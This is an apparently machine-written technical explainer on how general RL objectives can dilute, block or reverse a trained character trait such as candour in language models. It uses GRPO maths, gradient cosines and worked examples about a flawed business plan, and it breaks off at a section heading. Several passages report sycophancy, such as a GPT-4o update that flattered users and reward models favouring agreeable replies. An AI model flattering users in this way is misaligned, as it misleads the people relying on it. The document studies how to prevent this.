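# Gradient interference between character training and general helpfulness in mixed reinforcement learning

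## The two objectives and the training run they share

A large language model gets most of its knowledge from learning to predict text. Developers then turn it into an assistant in a second phase called post-training. Much of post-training is now reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, an automatic scorer rates them, and the training software adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make highly rated responses more likely. One run can reward correct mathematics, working code and pleasant conversation, as well as dispositions such as candour or openness to correction.

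The character objective is the part of training that rewards a chosen disposition, and the general objective is everything else rewarded in the same run. Both change the same weights. Interference occurs when the weight changes that serve one objective cancel or outweigh those that serve the other. The general objective usually has far more data, so the character trait is more likely to be weakened.

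### How developers train character

*Claude's Character* (2024) describes how Anthropic trained Claude 3, its first model to receive character training. Researchers wrote a list of traits in the first person, including "I don't just say what I think [people] want to hear". Claude then generated user messages relevant to a trait, wrote several responses to each message guided by the traits, and ranked its own responses by how well they fitted. Anthropic trained a preference model on those rankings, a second network that learns to predict which of two responses ranks higher, and used it to train the traits into Claude. The method is a variant of Constitutional AI, Anthropic's technique for replacing human feedback with a model's judgements based on written principles. No human rated the responses, but researchers checked by hand how each trait changed the model's behaviour.

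The online RLHF Book's *Product, UX, and Model Character* defines character training as the part of post-training that shapes the manner of a response rather than its content. Candour doesn't fit that definition well, because whether a reply mentions that a business plan cannot make money is surely a matter of content. Traits like this can therefore conflict with rewards for content as well as rewards for tone.

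Anthropic did not publish its code. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) released the first open version in *Open Character Training*. They trained 11 personas into each of three small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B). Each persona starts from a "constitution" of about ten first-person statements. A stronger teacher model answers prompts with the constitution in its context, and the student model answers the same prompts without it. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model, then moves the student towards the teacher's answers and away from its own. The student then writes 10,000 reflections on its own character and holds 2,000 conversations with itself, and the researchers fine-tune it on both.

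The second stage made the persona easier to recognise. When an earlier reply in the conversation came from the original model, before character training, a classifier recognised the persona in the fully trained Llama's next reply with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall, at most 1) of 0.95, against 0.79 after the first stage alone. The personas included "flourishing", a candid assistant that tells hard truths, and "sycophantic", which always agrees, so candour can be trained, at least in small models. But Maiya and colleagues started from models that had already finished their general training, and trained each persona separately, so their results show what character training achieves without a competing objective.

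The two objectives begin to compete when developers use reinforcement learning for character too, an approach Maiya and colleagues mention as a possible substitute for their first stage. The scorer is then a trait grader, a language model that gives a response a numerical score based on written criteria for the trait. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, used such criteria for a small part of an otherwise ordinary run at OpenAI.

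A personality reward can also change responses to prompts where it was never applied. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to a reward meant to encourage a user-selectable "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, this reward gave higher scores to outputs with creature words than to outputs without them. Training applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet as creature mentions increased under those instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion in responses without them. OpenAI points out that some of the later spread probably came from reusing model outputs as training data. Even so, nothing in reinforcement learning confines a weight change to the prompts that produced it, including changes that come from training on mathematics or chat.

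### An example: the flawed business plan

Suppose a user asks for help polishing a business plan in which the rent alone exceeds the expected revenue. A trait grader gives 1 to a reply that plainly tells the user the plan has a serious flaw, and 0 to any other reply. A helpfulness reward model, trained on people's choices between pairs of replies, tends to score agreeable replies higher. The numbers are invented, and the assumption that the helpfulness model favours agreeable replies needs some support.

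In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In an early assessment, the company said it believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI did not isolate the effect of the new reward.

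Human preference data in general leans less towards agreement than the episode might suggest. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measured how much more often people preferred the more agreeable reply than the less agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, 8.6 in votes from the public site Chatbot Arena, and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, which was collected across five countries. In many cases the user was right and agreeing was the proper answer. Where the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and slightly negative in Community Alignment.

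Automated judges can also favour agreement with the user. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write a grading rubric for "supportiveness", the rubric rewarded replies that "validate their views". They trained one set of small Llama models on rubrics for 20 such values and another set on opposite rubrics that played each value down. After 1,000 steps, the first set agreed inappropriately with users in 39.9% of test cases and the second in 36.9%. The researchers had picked values likely to show the effect, so the three-point difference is probably larger than a typical rubric would produce. A helpfulness reward could plausibly work against candour, but a developer should measure how much their own reward model favours agreement before attributing a loss of candour to it.

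### One step of training

The experiments on mixed training mostly use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a closely related algorithm. The "policy" is the model being trained. The Chinese developer DeepSeek introduced GRPO in its DeepSeekMath paper and later used it at larger scale for its reasoning model R1.

1. The model writes a group of G different responses to the same prompt. Sixteen is a common number.
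2. A scorer gives each response i a reward rᵢ.
3. The software converts rewards into advantages, Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ, where μ is the mean reward of the group and σ its standard deviation. (Practical versions add a tiny constant to σ to avoid dividing by zero.)
4. The software changes the weights so that the tokens, or word fragments, of responses with positive advantages become more probable and those of responses with negative advantages less probable. A clipping rule limits how far one step can move the model.

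The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the advantage depends entirely on a response's value relative to the others in its group, which is also why developers sample so many responses per prompt. A positive advantage means that a response scored above the group's mean, as *OR Else* (2026) puts it in its summary of the method. The response may still be poor.

If one of four replies to the business plan names the flaw, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The candid reply gets an advantage of +1.5 and each of the others gets −0.5, so the step makes candour more likely. If none of the replies names the flaw, or all four do, the rewards are equal, every advantage is 0, and the trait grader contributes nothing to the step.

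Each response has a direction in weight space that would make it more probable. An objective's task gradient is the average of these directions over all the objective's prompts, with each direction multiplied by its response's advantage. It gives the direction and size of the weight change that the objective would produce alone. The character and general objectives have separate task gradients, but the model receives a single update built from both.

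### Two ways of mixing

Developers can combine the objectives across prompts or within a response, and the difference decides which settings matter.

Mixing across prompts gives each prompt one kind of reward. An answer checker scores responses to mathematics problems, a set of tests scores responses to coding problems, and the trait grader scores responses to prompts such as the business plan. *Harmony in Diversity* (2026) writes the goal as maximising Σ α_d · E[R_d(p, y)], where d runs over the domains, R_d is the reward that domain d gives response y to prompt p, and E is the average over prompts and responses. The sampling weights α_d add up to 1, and each is the fraction of training examples, or of compute, that its domain receives.

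NVIDIA trained earlier generations of its Nemotron models on different tasks in separate stages, but *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes the move to training on all tasks at once. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a run for one model in that family that combined 21 training environments, including mathematics, code, safety and chat. NVIDIA found that training on one environment alone caused severe regressions on other benchmarks. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), each sample goes to the verifier or reward model of its own environment, with 16 responses per prompt and a batch size of 8,192. If the batch size counts responses, as batch sizes elsewhere in the paper do, a batch holds 512 prompts, and a character objective with a 5% share would get about 26 of them.

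When the objectives are on separate prompts, a candid reply competes only with other replies to the same business plan, and only the trait grader scores them. Any conflict arises later, when the software adds the contributions of all prompts into one weight change. Under standard GRPO, raising the share of trait prompts can strengthen the trait, but scaling up the trait reward does not. Multiplying that reward by ten multiplies both the numerator of the advantage and σ by ten, which leaves the advantages unchanged.

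Mixing within a response adds several rewards for the same text. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual form, r = w₁r₁ + … + wₙrₙ, where each w is a reward weight, the number that multiplies one reward. GRPO then computes advantages from the total. Here the helpfulness model and the trait grader both score every reply to the business plan, and the reward weights can change which replies score highest. In the table, the helpfulness weight stays at 1 and only the candour weight changes.

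| Reply to the flawed plan | Helpfulness score | Candour score | Advantage, candour weight 1 | Advantage, candour weight 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm praise | 0.9 | 0 | −0.71 | +1.20 |
| Praise with small tips | 0.8 | 0 | −1.00 | +0.24 |
| Names the flaw, offers a fix | 0.5 | 1 | +1.00 | −0.24 |
| Names the flaw bluntly | 0.4 | 1 | +0.71 | −1.20 |

At the lower weight, the training step makes candid replies rarer even though the trait grader still gives them full marks. This happens whenever the weight is below 0.4, the difference between the average helpfulness scores of the flattering and the candid replies. A small share of character prompts shrinks their contribution to the step but cannot reverse it, so that contribution still favours candour.

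Adding rewards together also loses information. Liu and colleagues give an example with two responses, each scored by two yes-or-no rewards. Totals of 0 and 1 produce advantages of −0.71 and +0.71, and so do totals of 0 and 2. Training therefore reinforces a reply that is both candid and helpful no more strongly than one that is only candid or only helpful.

OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update fits this second arrangement, since it describes several signals that rate a response and whose relative weighting shapes the outcome. Real runs often use both arrangements. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on a large model with a particular focus on Korean, describes separate groups of prompts for instruction following, human preference, tool use and safety, each with its own scoring, plus a format reward added on the same responses. The safety group includes prompts about the model's identity,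 graded against a written identity policy. This is about as close to a character objective as published recipes for large mixed runs come.

### When does the trait lose?

Training on the general objective can weaken candour even if nothing in that objective discourages it. *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on checkable answers, such as solutions to maths problems, tends to weaken a model's ability to express a persona, because the updates favour styles that go well with correct reasoning. The personas in that work came from instructions in the prompt, so the result bears only indirectly on traits trained into the weights, but it does suggest that rewarding correct answers can change a model's style.

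Suppose a mixed run ends and the model names the flaw in 35% of bad plans, up from 20%, where the developer had hoped for 80%. One explanation is dilution, in which the model learns the trait slowly because the character objective supplies a small part of each update. More character data or a longer run would fix that. Another is blocking, in which the trait stops improving below the level it reaches when trained alone, however many character examples the developer adds. The 35% is consistent with either explanation, and also with a trait grader so poor that the model would have stalled even without a competing objective. To tell these apart, the developer needs to know how the general objective affects the trait during training, and what level a specialist run, trained on the character objective alone, would have reached.

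## How the general objective slows, stops or reverses character learning

Each step of a mixed run changes the weights slightly, which makes the trait a little stronger or weaker. A well-known calculation from multi-task learning gives the size and direction of the change in the trait, based on the lengths of the two task gradients, the angle between them, and each objective's share of the step.

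### The effect of one mixed step

Let L_c be the character loss, such as minus the average trait reward, which falls as the model becomes more candid. Let g_c and g_h be the task gradients of the character and general objectives. The length of g_c is the rate at which L_c falls as the model's parameters move in the direction of g_c. If the objectives have weights w_c and w_h (0.05 and 0.95 when character training has a 5% share), a step with learning rate η changes the parameters by η(w_c g_c + w_h g_h).

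For a short step, the fall in L_c is the inner product of g_c with that change. An inner product multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results, so it is positive when the two point broadly the same way. This gives

ΔL_c ≈ −η (w_c ‖g_c‖² + w_h g_c·g_h),

where ‖g_c‖ is the length of g_c. Su, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *RM-OPD*, use the same formula, for any number of domains, to explain why language models trained to judge answers in mathematics, code and safety do worse when they learn all three together.

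The term w_c‖g_c‖² comes from the character prompts. A square cannot be negative, so these prompts on their own always lower the character loss. The term w_h g_c·g_h comes from the rest of the batch and equals w_h × ‖g_c‖ × ‖g_h‖ × ρ, where ρ is the gradient cosine. Mathematics or chat data therefore strengthens candour when ρ is positive and weakens it when ρ is negative. If ρ is negative, candour declines overall once w_h‖g_h‖ × |ρ| exceeds w_c‖g_c‖.

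### Three cases at a 5% share

A specialist run would put the whole step into the character objective and lower the loss by η‖g_c‖². The table gives a mixed step's progress as a percentage of that reduction. The last column assumes that the training software rescales every step in both runs to the same length.

| Gradient cosine | Length of general gradient (character gradient = 1) | Progress, plain step | Progress, rescaled step |
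|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5% | 5.3% |
| 0 | 5 | 5% | 1.1% |
| −0.1 | 1 | −4.5% | −4.8% |
| −0.1 | 5 | −42.5% | −9.0% |

When the character and general gradients have a cosine of 0 and equal length, the model still learns the trait, but slowly. It needs about 20 mixed steps to learn as much of the trait as it would in one specialist step.

If the cosine is still 0, a longer general gradient does not affect the trait to first order in a plain step, because the two gradients are at right angles. But a longer general gradient does slow trait learning when the combined update is rescaled to a fixed length. If the general gradient is five times longer, it contributes 0.95 × 5 = 4.75 to the combined update and the trait contributes 0.05, so the trait supplies about 1% of the rescaled step. The developer then needs about 95 steps in place of one. Trait learning also slows without automatic rescaling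 if the developer lowers the learning rate to keep the largest gradient stable. *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs* (2025) found gradients up to 5.7 times longer for one task than for others, and points out that a lower global rate leaves the tasks with small gradients under-trained.

A cosine of −0.1 corresponds to an angle of about 96 degrees, just past perpendicular, but it can undo the trait when character prompts make up 5% of the mix. The character prompts contribute 0.05‖g_c‖² and the general prompts subtract 0.095‖g_c‖‖g_h‖, so the trait gains only if its gradient is more than 1.9 times as long as the general one. If the gradients are equally long, the character share must exceed about 9% for the trait to make any progress. If the general gradient is five times longer, the share must exceed a third. Conversely, a cosine of +0.1 at equal lengths raises progress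 from 5% to 14.5%, and most of the trait's improvement then comes from the general prompts.

Most measurements of how often the cosine is negative concern skills rather than character. *PiKE* (2025) reports that task gradients in large language model training rarely conflict and are usually aligned or nearly perpendicular. In *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026), Zhu, Jin and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model separately on mathematics, science, logic and code, then compared the total weight changes. The cosines between tasks were around 0.00001 after reinforcement learning with GRPO, and 0.1 or more after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates given answers.

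Their explanation is that GRPO's advantages sum to zero within each group, so whatever all the responses to a prompt have in common cancels out and only their differences affect the weight update. The gradients from two tasks then overlap less, which makes them less likely to conflict.

Although the updates were perpendicular, mixed training raised scores by only 12.6% on average over the starting model in the same experiments, while training on one task after another raised them by 24.9%. Zhu and colleagues did not investigate the gap, but they suggest that unequal gradient sizes may have caused it, which would make it a case of dilution. The cosine between the end results of separate runs also does not show how the task gradients interact at a given moment in a mixed run. The tasks did not include a character objective, and candour and pleasant chat surely overlap more than logic puzzles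 and code do.

### When a step is too long for the formula

The one-step formula treats the character loss as a straight slope. Real losses bend, and a second-order term accounts for it:

½ η² h ‖w_c g_c + w_h g_h‖²,

where h is the curvature of the character loss along the combined update, meaning how quickly its slope changes in that direction. This term is added to ΔL_c. If h is positive, it reduces the gain or turns it into a loss. *ACE-Brain-0* (2026), on a model that controls several kinds of robot body, derives a bound of this type by replacing h with a single worst-case constant.

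Curvature matters more in a mixed run because the general gradient lengthens the step without improving the trait. Even a general gradient perpendicular to the character gradient is therefore harmless only when steps are short. If the two gradients again have equal lengths and a cosine of 0, and h is the same in both directions, curvature cancels the whole gain at ηh = 2 in a specialist run and at ηh = 0.11 with a 5% character share. The learning rate at which the trait stops improving is thus about 18 times lower in the mixed run, or about 450 times lower if the general gradient is five times longer than the character gradient.

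*Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) argues that conflicting gradients do serious damage when they also differ in length and the curvature is high. Conflict alone is tolerable, since the average of the gradients is still the right direction for the combined objective. With high curvature, though, the slope at the starting point overstates the improvement on the dominant task and understates the damage to the other. In the paper's two-dimensional example, an optimiser follows one task's steep valley and stalls at a point where all three conditions hold. The proposed remedy is to remove the conflicting part of each gradient.

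In language models, one reinforcement learning step is probably too short for curvature to matter much. Zhu and colleagues found that the total weight change after reinforcement learning was over a hundred times smaller than after supervised fine-tuning. But the gradients change as the weights move, so a cosine measured before a step is a poor guide to what happens ten steps later. *One Step, One Lead* (2026) tested this by following one update with a chat update and measuring the damage to held-out mathematics. Inner products measured at a single point did not predict which of 32 repetitions would show the most damage. How much the second update reversed the first one's effect on the model's outputs did predict the damage, but weakly (rank correlation 0.40, 95% interval 0.05 to 0.69).

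### What clipping and Adam change

Developers almost always modify the combined gradient before applying it. If its length exceeds a threshold, gradient clipping shortens it by multiplying every entry by the same factor. In the table's rescaled case, the threshold is 1 and the combined gradient has length 4.75, so the factor is 0.21 and the trait's contribution shrinks from 0.05 to about 0.01. Because the factor is positive, clipping can slow the trait's learning but can't turn a gain into a loss.

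The general objective can also slow learning of the trait when the two objectives update no weights in common. Hao, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *After Cooperation Is Learned*, prove this for small game-playing agents that have a policy and a "critic", a part of the network that estimates future reward. They blocked the critic's gradient from the layers it shared with the policy. That gradient still counted towards the total gradient length used for clipping, so when it was large, clipping shortened the policy's step. In a language model, large gradients from a batch of hard coding problems, for example, would shrink the candour update for that step in the same way.

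The optimiser Adam keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient and divides the weight's update by the square root of that average, so weights with a history of large gradients get a lower effective learning rate. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *AdaTask*, trained a small network on two artificial regression tasks, one with coefficients about ten times larger than most of the other's. They used RMSProp, a close relative of Adam. The task with the larger coefficients dominated almost all of the shared weights and set their effective learning rate far lower than the other task would have had alone.

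Adam doesn't compensate for an objective's small size on weights that a larger objective also uses, but it may on other weights. *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning* (Elich, Kirchdorfer and colleagues, 2023) proves that Adam cancels any constant scaling of a task's loss in the parts of a network that serve only that task, but not in the shared part. A language model has no separate part for candour, but if the character gradient falls largely on weights that the general objective doesn't use, Adam should enlarge those steps in the same way, and the model would learn the trait faster than the 1% figure implies. It is unknown whether any real trait behaves like this.

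*MAdam* (Liu, Saluja and colleagues, 2026) shows that Adam can also turn an update that would strengthen the trait into one that weakens it. Suppose a model has two weights, the character gradient is (2, 1), and the combined update is (2, −1). The inner product is 4 − 1 = 3, so a plain step makes the model more candid. Now suppose that past gradients on the first weight were ten times larger than on the second. Adam divides the first entry of the update by 10 and the second by 1, so the inner product becomes 0.4 − 1 = −0.6, and the same data in the same proportions makes the model less candid. A developer who computes cosines from raw gradients would miss this reversal.

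### When the trait grader produces no update

So far we have assumed that the character gradient has a fixed length. In reinforcement learning, its length depends on what the model happens to write, and it can be zero.

When a yes-or-no grader scores replies for candor, GRPO can learn from a group only if it contains both candid and uncandid replies. If each reply is candid with probability p, a group of G replies contains both kinds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G. For a model that names the flaw in 2% of its replies, only about 15% of groups of eight are mixed. At 20%, about 83% are.

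When character prompts are a small share of the batch, a low rate of candid replies weakens their effect further. In the large NVIDIA batch described earlier, a 5% share came to about 26 prompts with 16 replies each. If the model is candid 2% of the time, only about seven of those prompts would produce any update, and the rest of the step would come from the general objective.

*SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) derives the same probability, along with the success rate below which most groups carry no gradient. For groups of eight, that threshold is about 8%. At the worst point of training in its experiments, 85% of groups carried no gradient and the model had effectively stopped learning. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that the usual metrics, loss curves and accuracy, look stable while updates stop having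 any effect.

Silent groups are the extreme case of a more general result. In *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) prove that the expected gradient for a prompt shrinks towards zero as the standard deviation of its rewards does, even if the average reward is far below the maximum. They consider this likely when training tries to reverse an existing behaviour, and training candour into an agreeable model fits that description. In three of the seven text-generation datasets they examined, many prompts had nearly constant but poor rewards, and reinforcement learning barely improved those rewards. Adam didn't help, because it rescales the gradient of the whole batch, so these prompts still contribute the same tiny share. Supervised fine-tuning avoids the problem because a candid answer in the training data produces an update however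 unlikely the model was to write it. On some of the datasets, brief supervised fine-tuning on 1% of the prompts let later reinforcement learning reach 96% of the reward that it reached after fine-tuning on all of them.

A grader with a finer scale partly solves the problem. *GoLongRL* (2026) shows that when the software subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, a task's gradient grows with the variance of its rewards within each prompt. Tasks with continuous scores can then dominate tasks with yes-or-no scores. A binary candour grader beside a continuous helpfulness score would start at a disadvantage unrelated to its share of the training mix. Standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which removes much of this imbalance but also amplifies small differences in score. If eight flattering replies score between 0.10 and 0.12 on a ten-point rubric converted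 to decimals, GRPO scales those differences up to full-sized advantages, and the model learns from the grader's noise.

Signal loss is more harmful when a trait is rare than when it is common. Models that are candid 2% and 98% of the time both get no signal about candor from 85% of groups. If the general objective starts to erode candor in the 98% model, more groups contain both candid and non-candid replies, so the grader's scores produce a stronger update toward candor. In the 2% model, any erosion makes candid replies rarer and shrinks the update that could have restored them.

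### Ray interference

A rare trait gets weak updates, which keep it rare. In *Ray Interference*, Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019) analyzed what happens when this feedback loop is combined with a second objective whose gradient conflicts with the first. They found that long plateaus occur when the objectives interfere negatively through shared parameters and the agent also learns more slowly on whatever it currently does badly.

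Their minimal example has two situations and two possible actions, with a reward of 1 for choosing the action that matches the situation. The agent has one parameter for each situation and a third that both share. Raising the shared parameter favours the first action everywhere, so it helps in one situation and hurts in the other. Let J₁ and J₂ be the probabilities of acting correctly in each, and write a = J₁(1 − J₁) and b = J₂(1 − J₂). The two gradients always have a cosine of −½, and following their sum gives

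dJ₁/dt = 2a² − ab,
dJ₂/dt = 2b² − ab.

These come from the one-step formula with equal weights, where 2a² is the squared length of the first gradient and −ab is the inner product of the two gradients. J₁ falls whenever b is more than twice a.

Now let J₁ be candour, starting at 2%, and J₂ be mathematics, starting at 30%. Then a is about 0.02 and b is 0.21, so candour falls while mathematics improves. Solving the equations from these values shows candour falling to between 0.1% and 0.2%, and rising again only once mathematics is above 99%. By then a is so small that candour improves at less than a hundredth of the rate it would have had at 2% if trained alone. On a chart of total reward, this looks like a long flat stretch, which an observer could easily take for the end of training.

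Supervised learning on the same problem has the same cosine of −½ but no plateau, because its gradients depend differently on performance, J. In on-policy reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from its own current behaviour, each gradient is proportional to J(1 − J), which is close to zero for an agent that almost never acts correctly. In supervised learning it is proportional to 1 − J, which is largest for such an agent. From the same starting point of 2% and 30%, supervised learning improves both from the first step. Schaul and colleagues confirmed that the plateaus largely disappear without interference, for example with separate networks, or without on-policy learning, for example with random exploration that supplies correct actions regardless of skill.

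Unequal starting levels made flat plateaus more likely, which suggests that a new trait may be more likely to stall when trained alongside established skills. With eight interfering components, the agent typically learned a few first and then the rest one at a time, and each plateau was much longer than the last.

These results all come from small artificial agents, not language models, and Schaul and colleagues stress that plateaus are far from universal even in complex reinforcement learning. The cosine of −½ is also much more negative than the nearly perpendicular updates found for language model skills. GRPO also weakens the second condition somewhat. It divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which makes the average gradient, for large groups, proportional to the square root of J(1 − J). When J is 2%, the gradient is therefore about a quarter of its maximum rather than a thirteenth,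 though it still goes to zero as candid replies disappear.

One fairly direct test in a language model comes from *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026), which trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems that it had failed in all of 128 attempts. When an equal number of easier problems, which the model solved about 30% of the time, were mixed in, performance on the hard set rose faster at first but levelled off below what training on the hard problems alone achieved. In runs with just one hard and one easy problem, an unrelated easy problem drastically slowed learning on the hard one, while a closely related easy problem of similar difficulty did much less harm. Qu and colleagues attribute this to ray interference. The result at least shows the pattern in a language model trained with GRPO, and a model that is rarely candid is in much the same position as one that rarely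 solves a problem. But a hard proof may require a long chain of new reasoning, whereas any chat model can already write "this plan loses money", so training might well get candour past the plateau more easily.

### Five ways a trait can fall short

These mechanisms lead to five outcomes, including dilution and blocking. All five can look alike on a chart of the trait score.

| Outcome | What happens |
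|---|---|
| Dilution | The model still learns the trait, but more slowly, because the character objective supplies a small part of each update. |
| Blocking | The trait stops improving below the level it reaches when trained alone, however many character examples the developer adds. |
| Reversal | Updates for the general objective undo a trait that the model had already learned. |
| Signal loss | Sampled responses no longer differ in the trait, so its reward produces no update. |
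| Context-limited learning | The trait appears on prompts like those used to train it and not elsewhere. |

When the cosine is near zero, the formula predicts dilution. The trait keeps rising, but at 5% or 1% of the specialist rate, so its curve has the expected shape stretched over a longer time.

Blocking requires either a negative cosine (ρ) between the character and general gradients or a plateau. The character gradient usually shrinks as a model gets better at the trait, and the trait stalls when w_c‖g_c‖ has fallen to w_h‖g_h‖ × |ρ|. Adding more examples at the same share lengthens the run without changing that balance. A larger share changes it, so the term "blocking" is best kept for stalls that persist at any share the developer can accept. The nearest published case is the lower plateau that Qu and colleagues found on hard problems, though they did not vary the share across its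 whole range.

Reversal occurs when the same imbalance acts on a trait that is already strong. The games studied by Hao and colleagues isolate this case, because every run began with agents that already cooperated. When the critic's gradient could change the layers shared with the policy, larger reward scales made the agents more likely to stop cooperating under further training, even though scaling all rewards leaves the best strategy unchanged. When that gradient was blocked, the agents nearly always kept cooperating. The effect depended on the optimiser, and in some settings agents stopped cooperating even without a critic.

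Su and colleagues report a milder effect in language models. They added training domains one at a time, and their judge's accuracy on safety questions fell from 71.9% to 68.9% when they added mathematics and to 68.0% when they added code, then rose to 82.2% when they added safety data. Over the same sequence, its accuracy on mathematics reached 96.4% and then fell to 92.6%. Judging safety is closer to a disposition than the other tasks here, though it isn't one itself.

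Signal loss can stall character learning even when gradients do not conflict. It can also occur in a specialist run if the starting model almost never shows the trait. Mixing makes it more likely because the general objective can make candid replies too rare to appear reliably in the sampled groups.

Context-limited learning follows from applying the one-step formula to prompts that are not in the character data. Suppose the developer trains candour on business plans and then checks it on code reviews. Candour in code reviews has its own gradient, g_r, and one mixed step changes its loss by about

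−η (w_c g_r·g_c + w_h g_r·g_h).

In code reviews, g_r·g_c replaces the squared length, so the character data is no longer guaranteed to help. If candour about business plans and candour about code share few weights, g_r·g_c is close to zero, and the general objective determines what happens in code reviews. Meanwhile, the trait score on business plans can keep rising. Some habits carry over readily, as goblin mentions in OpenAI's models did when they spread well beyond the prompts where the Nerdy reward applied, but a developer can't assume that desirable habits will.

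### Conflict in the rewards or in the weights

A negative cosine between the candour and helpfulness gradients could have either of two causes, and the cosine alone can't distinguish them. The two rewards might be highest for different replies, in which case no training method can maximise both. Or the rewards might be compatible but their weight updates interfere with each other, a problem that a better method could fix.

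A real trade-off exists when the two rewards rank the same replies in opposite orders. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) shows that, when the rewards score the same response, an objective improves to first order if its reward has a positive covariance with the combined score across the replies the model samples for each prompt. It gets worse if the covariance is negative. In the earlier table of four replies to the flawed plan, the candour score has a variance of 0.25 and a covariance of −0.1 with the helpfulness score. With a candour weight of w, its covariance with the combined score is 0.25w − 0.1, which is positive only if w is above 0.4, the same threshold found earlier by comparing averages. This threshold depends only on the scores, so a model with unlimited capacity would face it too.

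The rule applies only to replies that the model currently writes. A fifth reply that named the flaw, suggested a cheaper site and polished the rest of the plan might score 0.95 for helpfulness and 1 for candour. If the model never writes that reply, the sampled replies show a trade-off that better exploration would remove. Lu and Jiang note that the covariance can change sign during training for this reason, even where the objectives are compatible in principle.

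Their experiments with rewards for accuracy, brevity and clarity in mathematics answers support the same point. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy declined from its peak under nearly every weighting method they tried, while brevity and clarity improved. On Qwen3-1.7B, eight of ten methods improved all three with the same rewards and procedure, so the rewards alone can't explain the difference between the models.

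A developer can check for opposite rankings before mixed training by sampling replies from the starting model and scoring each with both graders. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) did this with pairs of reward models for summaries. It measured the fraction of reply pairs that both models put in the same order, where 50% is chance. A grader of summary quality and a grader of faithfulness to the source agreed on 43.6% of pairs, which is a mild conflict. For the four replies to the business plan, the graders disagree on every pair in which only one reply is candid.

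Comparing the helpfulness and candour graders is worthwhile even when the run keeps the two objectives on separate prompts. A helpfulness model that rewards flattery about cover letters can teach the policy to flatter users about their business plans, even if it never scores a business plan during training. Running that model offline on the candour prompts would reveal where it disagrees with the candour grader. If the two graders' rankings of replies are similar or unrelated, and candour still suffers in the mixed run, interference through shared weights becomes the more likely explanation.

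Stronger evidence for interference through shared weights comes from a single model that does well on everything when trained another way. Su and colleagues trained a specialist judge for each domain, then trained one student on its own outputs, with the matching specialist supplying token-by-token corrections. The student roughly equalled the specialists on safety, mathematics and code, and beat them in places, while ordinary mixed training fell short. This rules out the idea that the three skills were incompatible in one set of weights. It doesn't show how much of the shortfall came from conflicting gradients, because the student also received much denser feedback than a single reward per answer. Nobody has yet published the equivalent experiment for candour and helpfulness, where a real trade-off is much more plausible.

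## Training character together with general skills, before them, after them or separately

A developer can train a character trait in the same run as general skills, in a stage before or after them, or in a separate copy of the model from which the trait is later transferred. The controlled comparisons of these schedules used models of 4 to 8 billion parameters and covered mathematics, chat, instruction following and similar domains, but not character traits such as candour.

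The mechanisms should carry over to character training better than the numbers do. A later stage can overwrite earlier learning of any kind, and any domain is learned more slowly when it has a small share of the prompts. Two of the tested domains also resemble character training. Chat is open-ended, and a reward model scores it much as a trait grader scores candour. Instruction following has little in common with mathematics or code, so training on either helps it little, and the same may well be true of candour.

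Character traits differ from skills such as mathematics mainly in where they have to appear. A model needs mathematical skill only on mathematics problems, and the prompt makes clear which skill applies. A trait such as candour has to appear when a user submits a faulty proof, a buggy program or a hopeless business plan, and the general objective also trains on these kinds of prompt. A schedule that scores well by keeping domains separate could therefore still fail to instil a trait.

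### The case for each schedule

In a mixed run, the character objective contributes to every update, so it can counter character erosion as long as the model still writes some candid replies. However, the two objectives dilute each other and must share the same training settings.

Training character first makes candid replies common early on, which guards against signal loss. But the character share is zero in the general stage that follows, so only the inner product g_c·g_h remains in the one-step formula. If that product is negative, general training weakens the trait and nothing restores it.

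Training character last gives it the whole batch and leaves no later stage to undo it. But this order may damage general skills, and the general stage may make the model's replies less varied and so harder for the trait grader to tell apart. Separate stages, in either order, allow separate settings. *Open-MOPD* (2026) gives the example of Nemotron-Cascade, which trains each domain in its own reinforcement learning stage with its own data and settings.

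The remaining option is to train one specialist per objective from the same starting model and then combine them. The objectives don't interfere with each other during training, but the developer pays for several runs, and the combined model may lose part of the character trait.

### Chat and mathematics in either order

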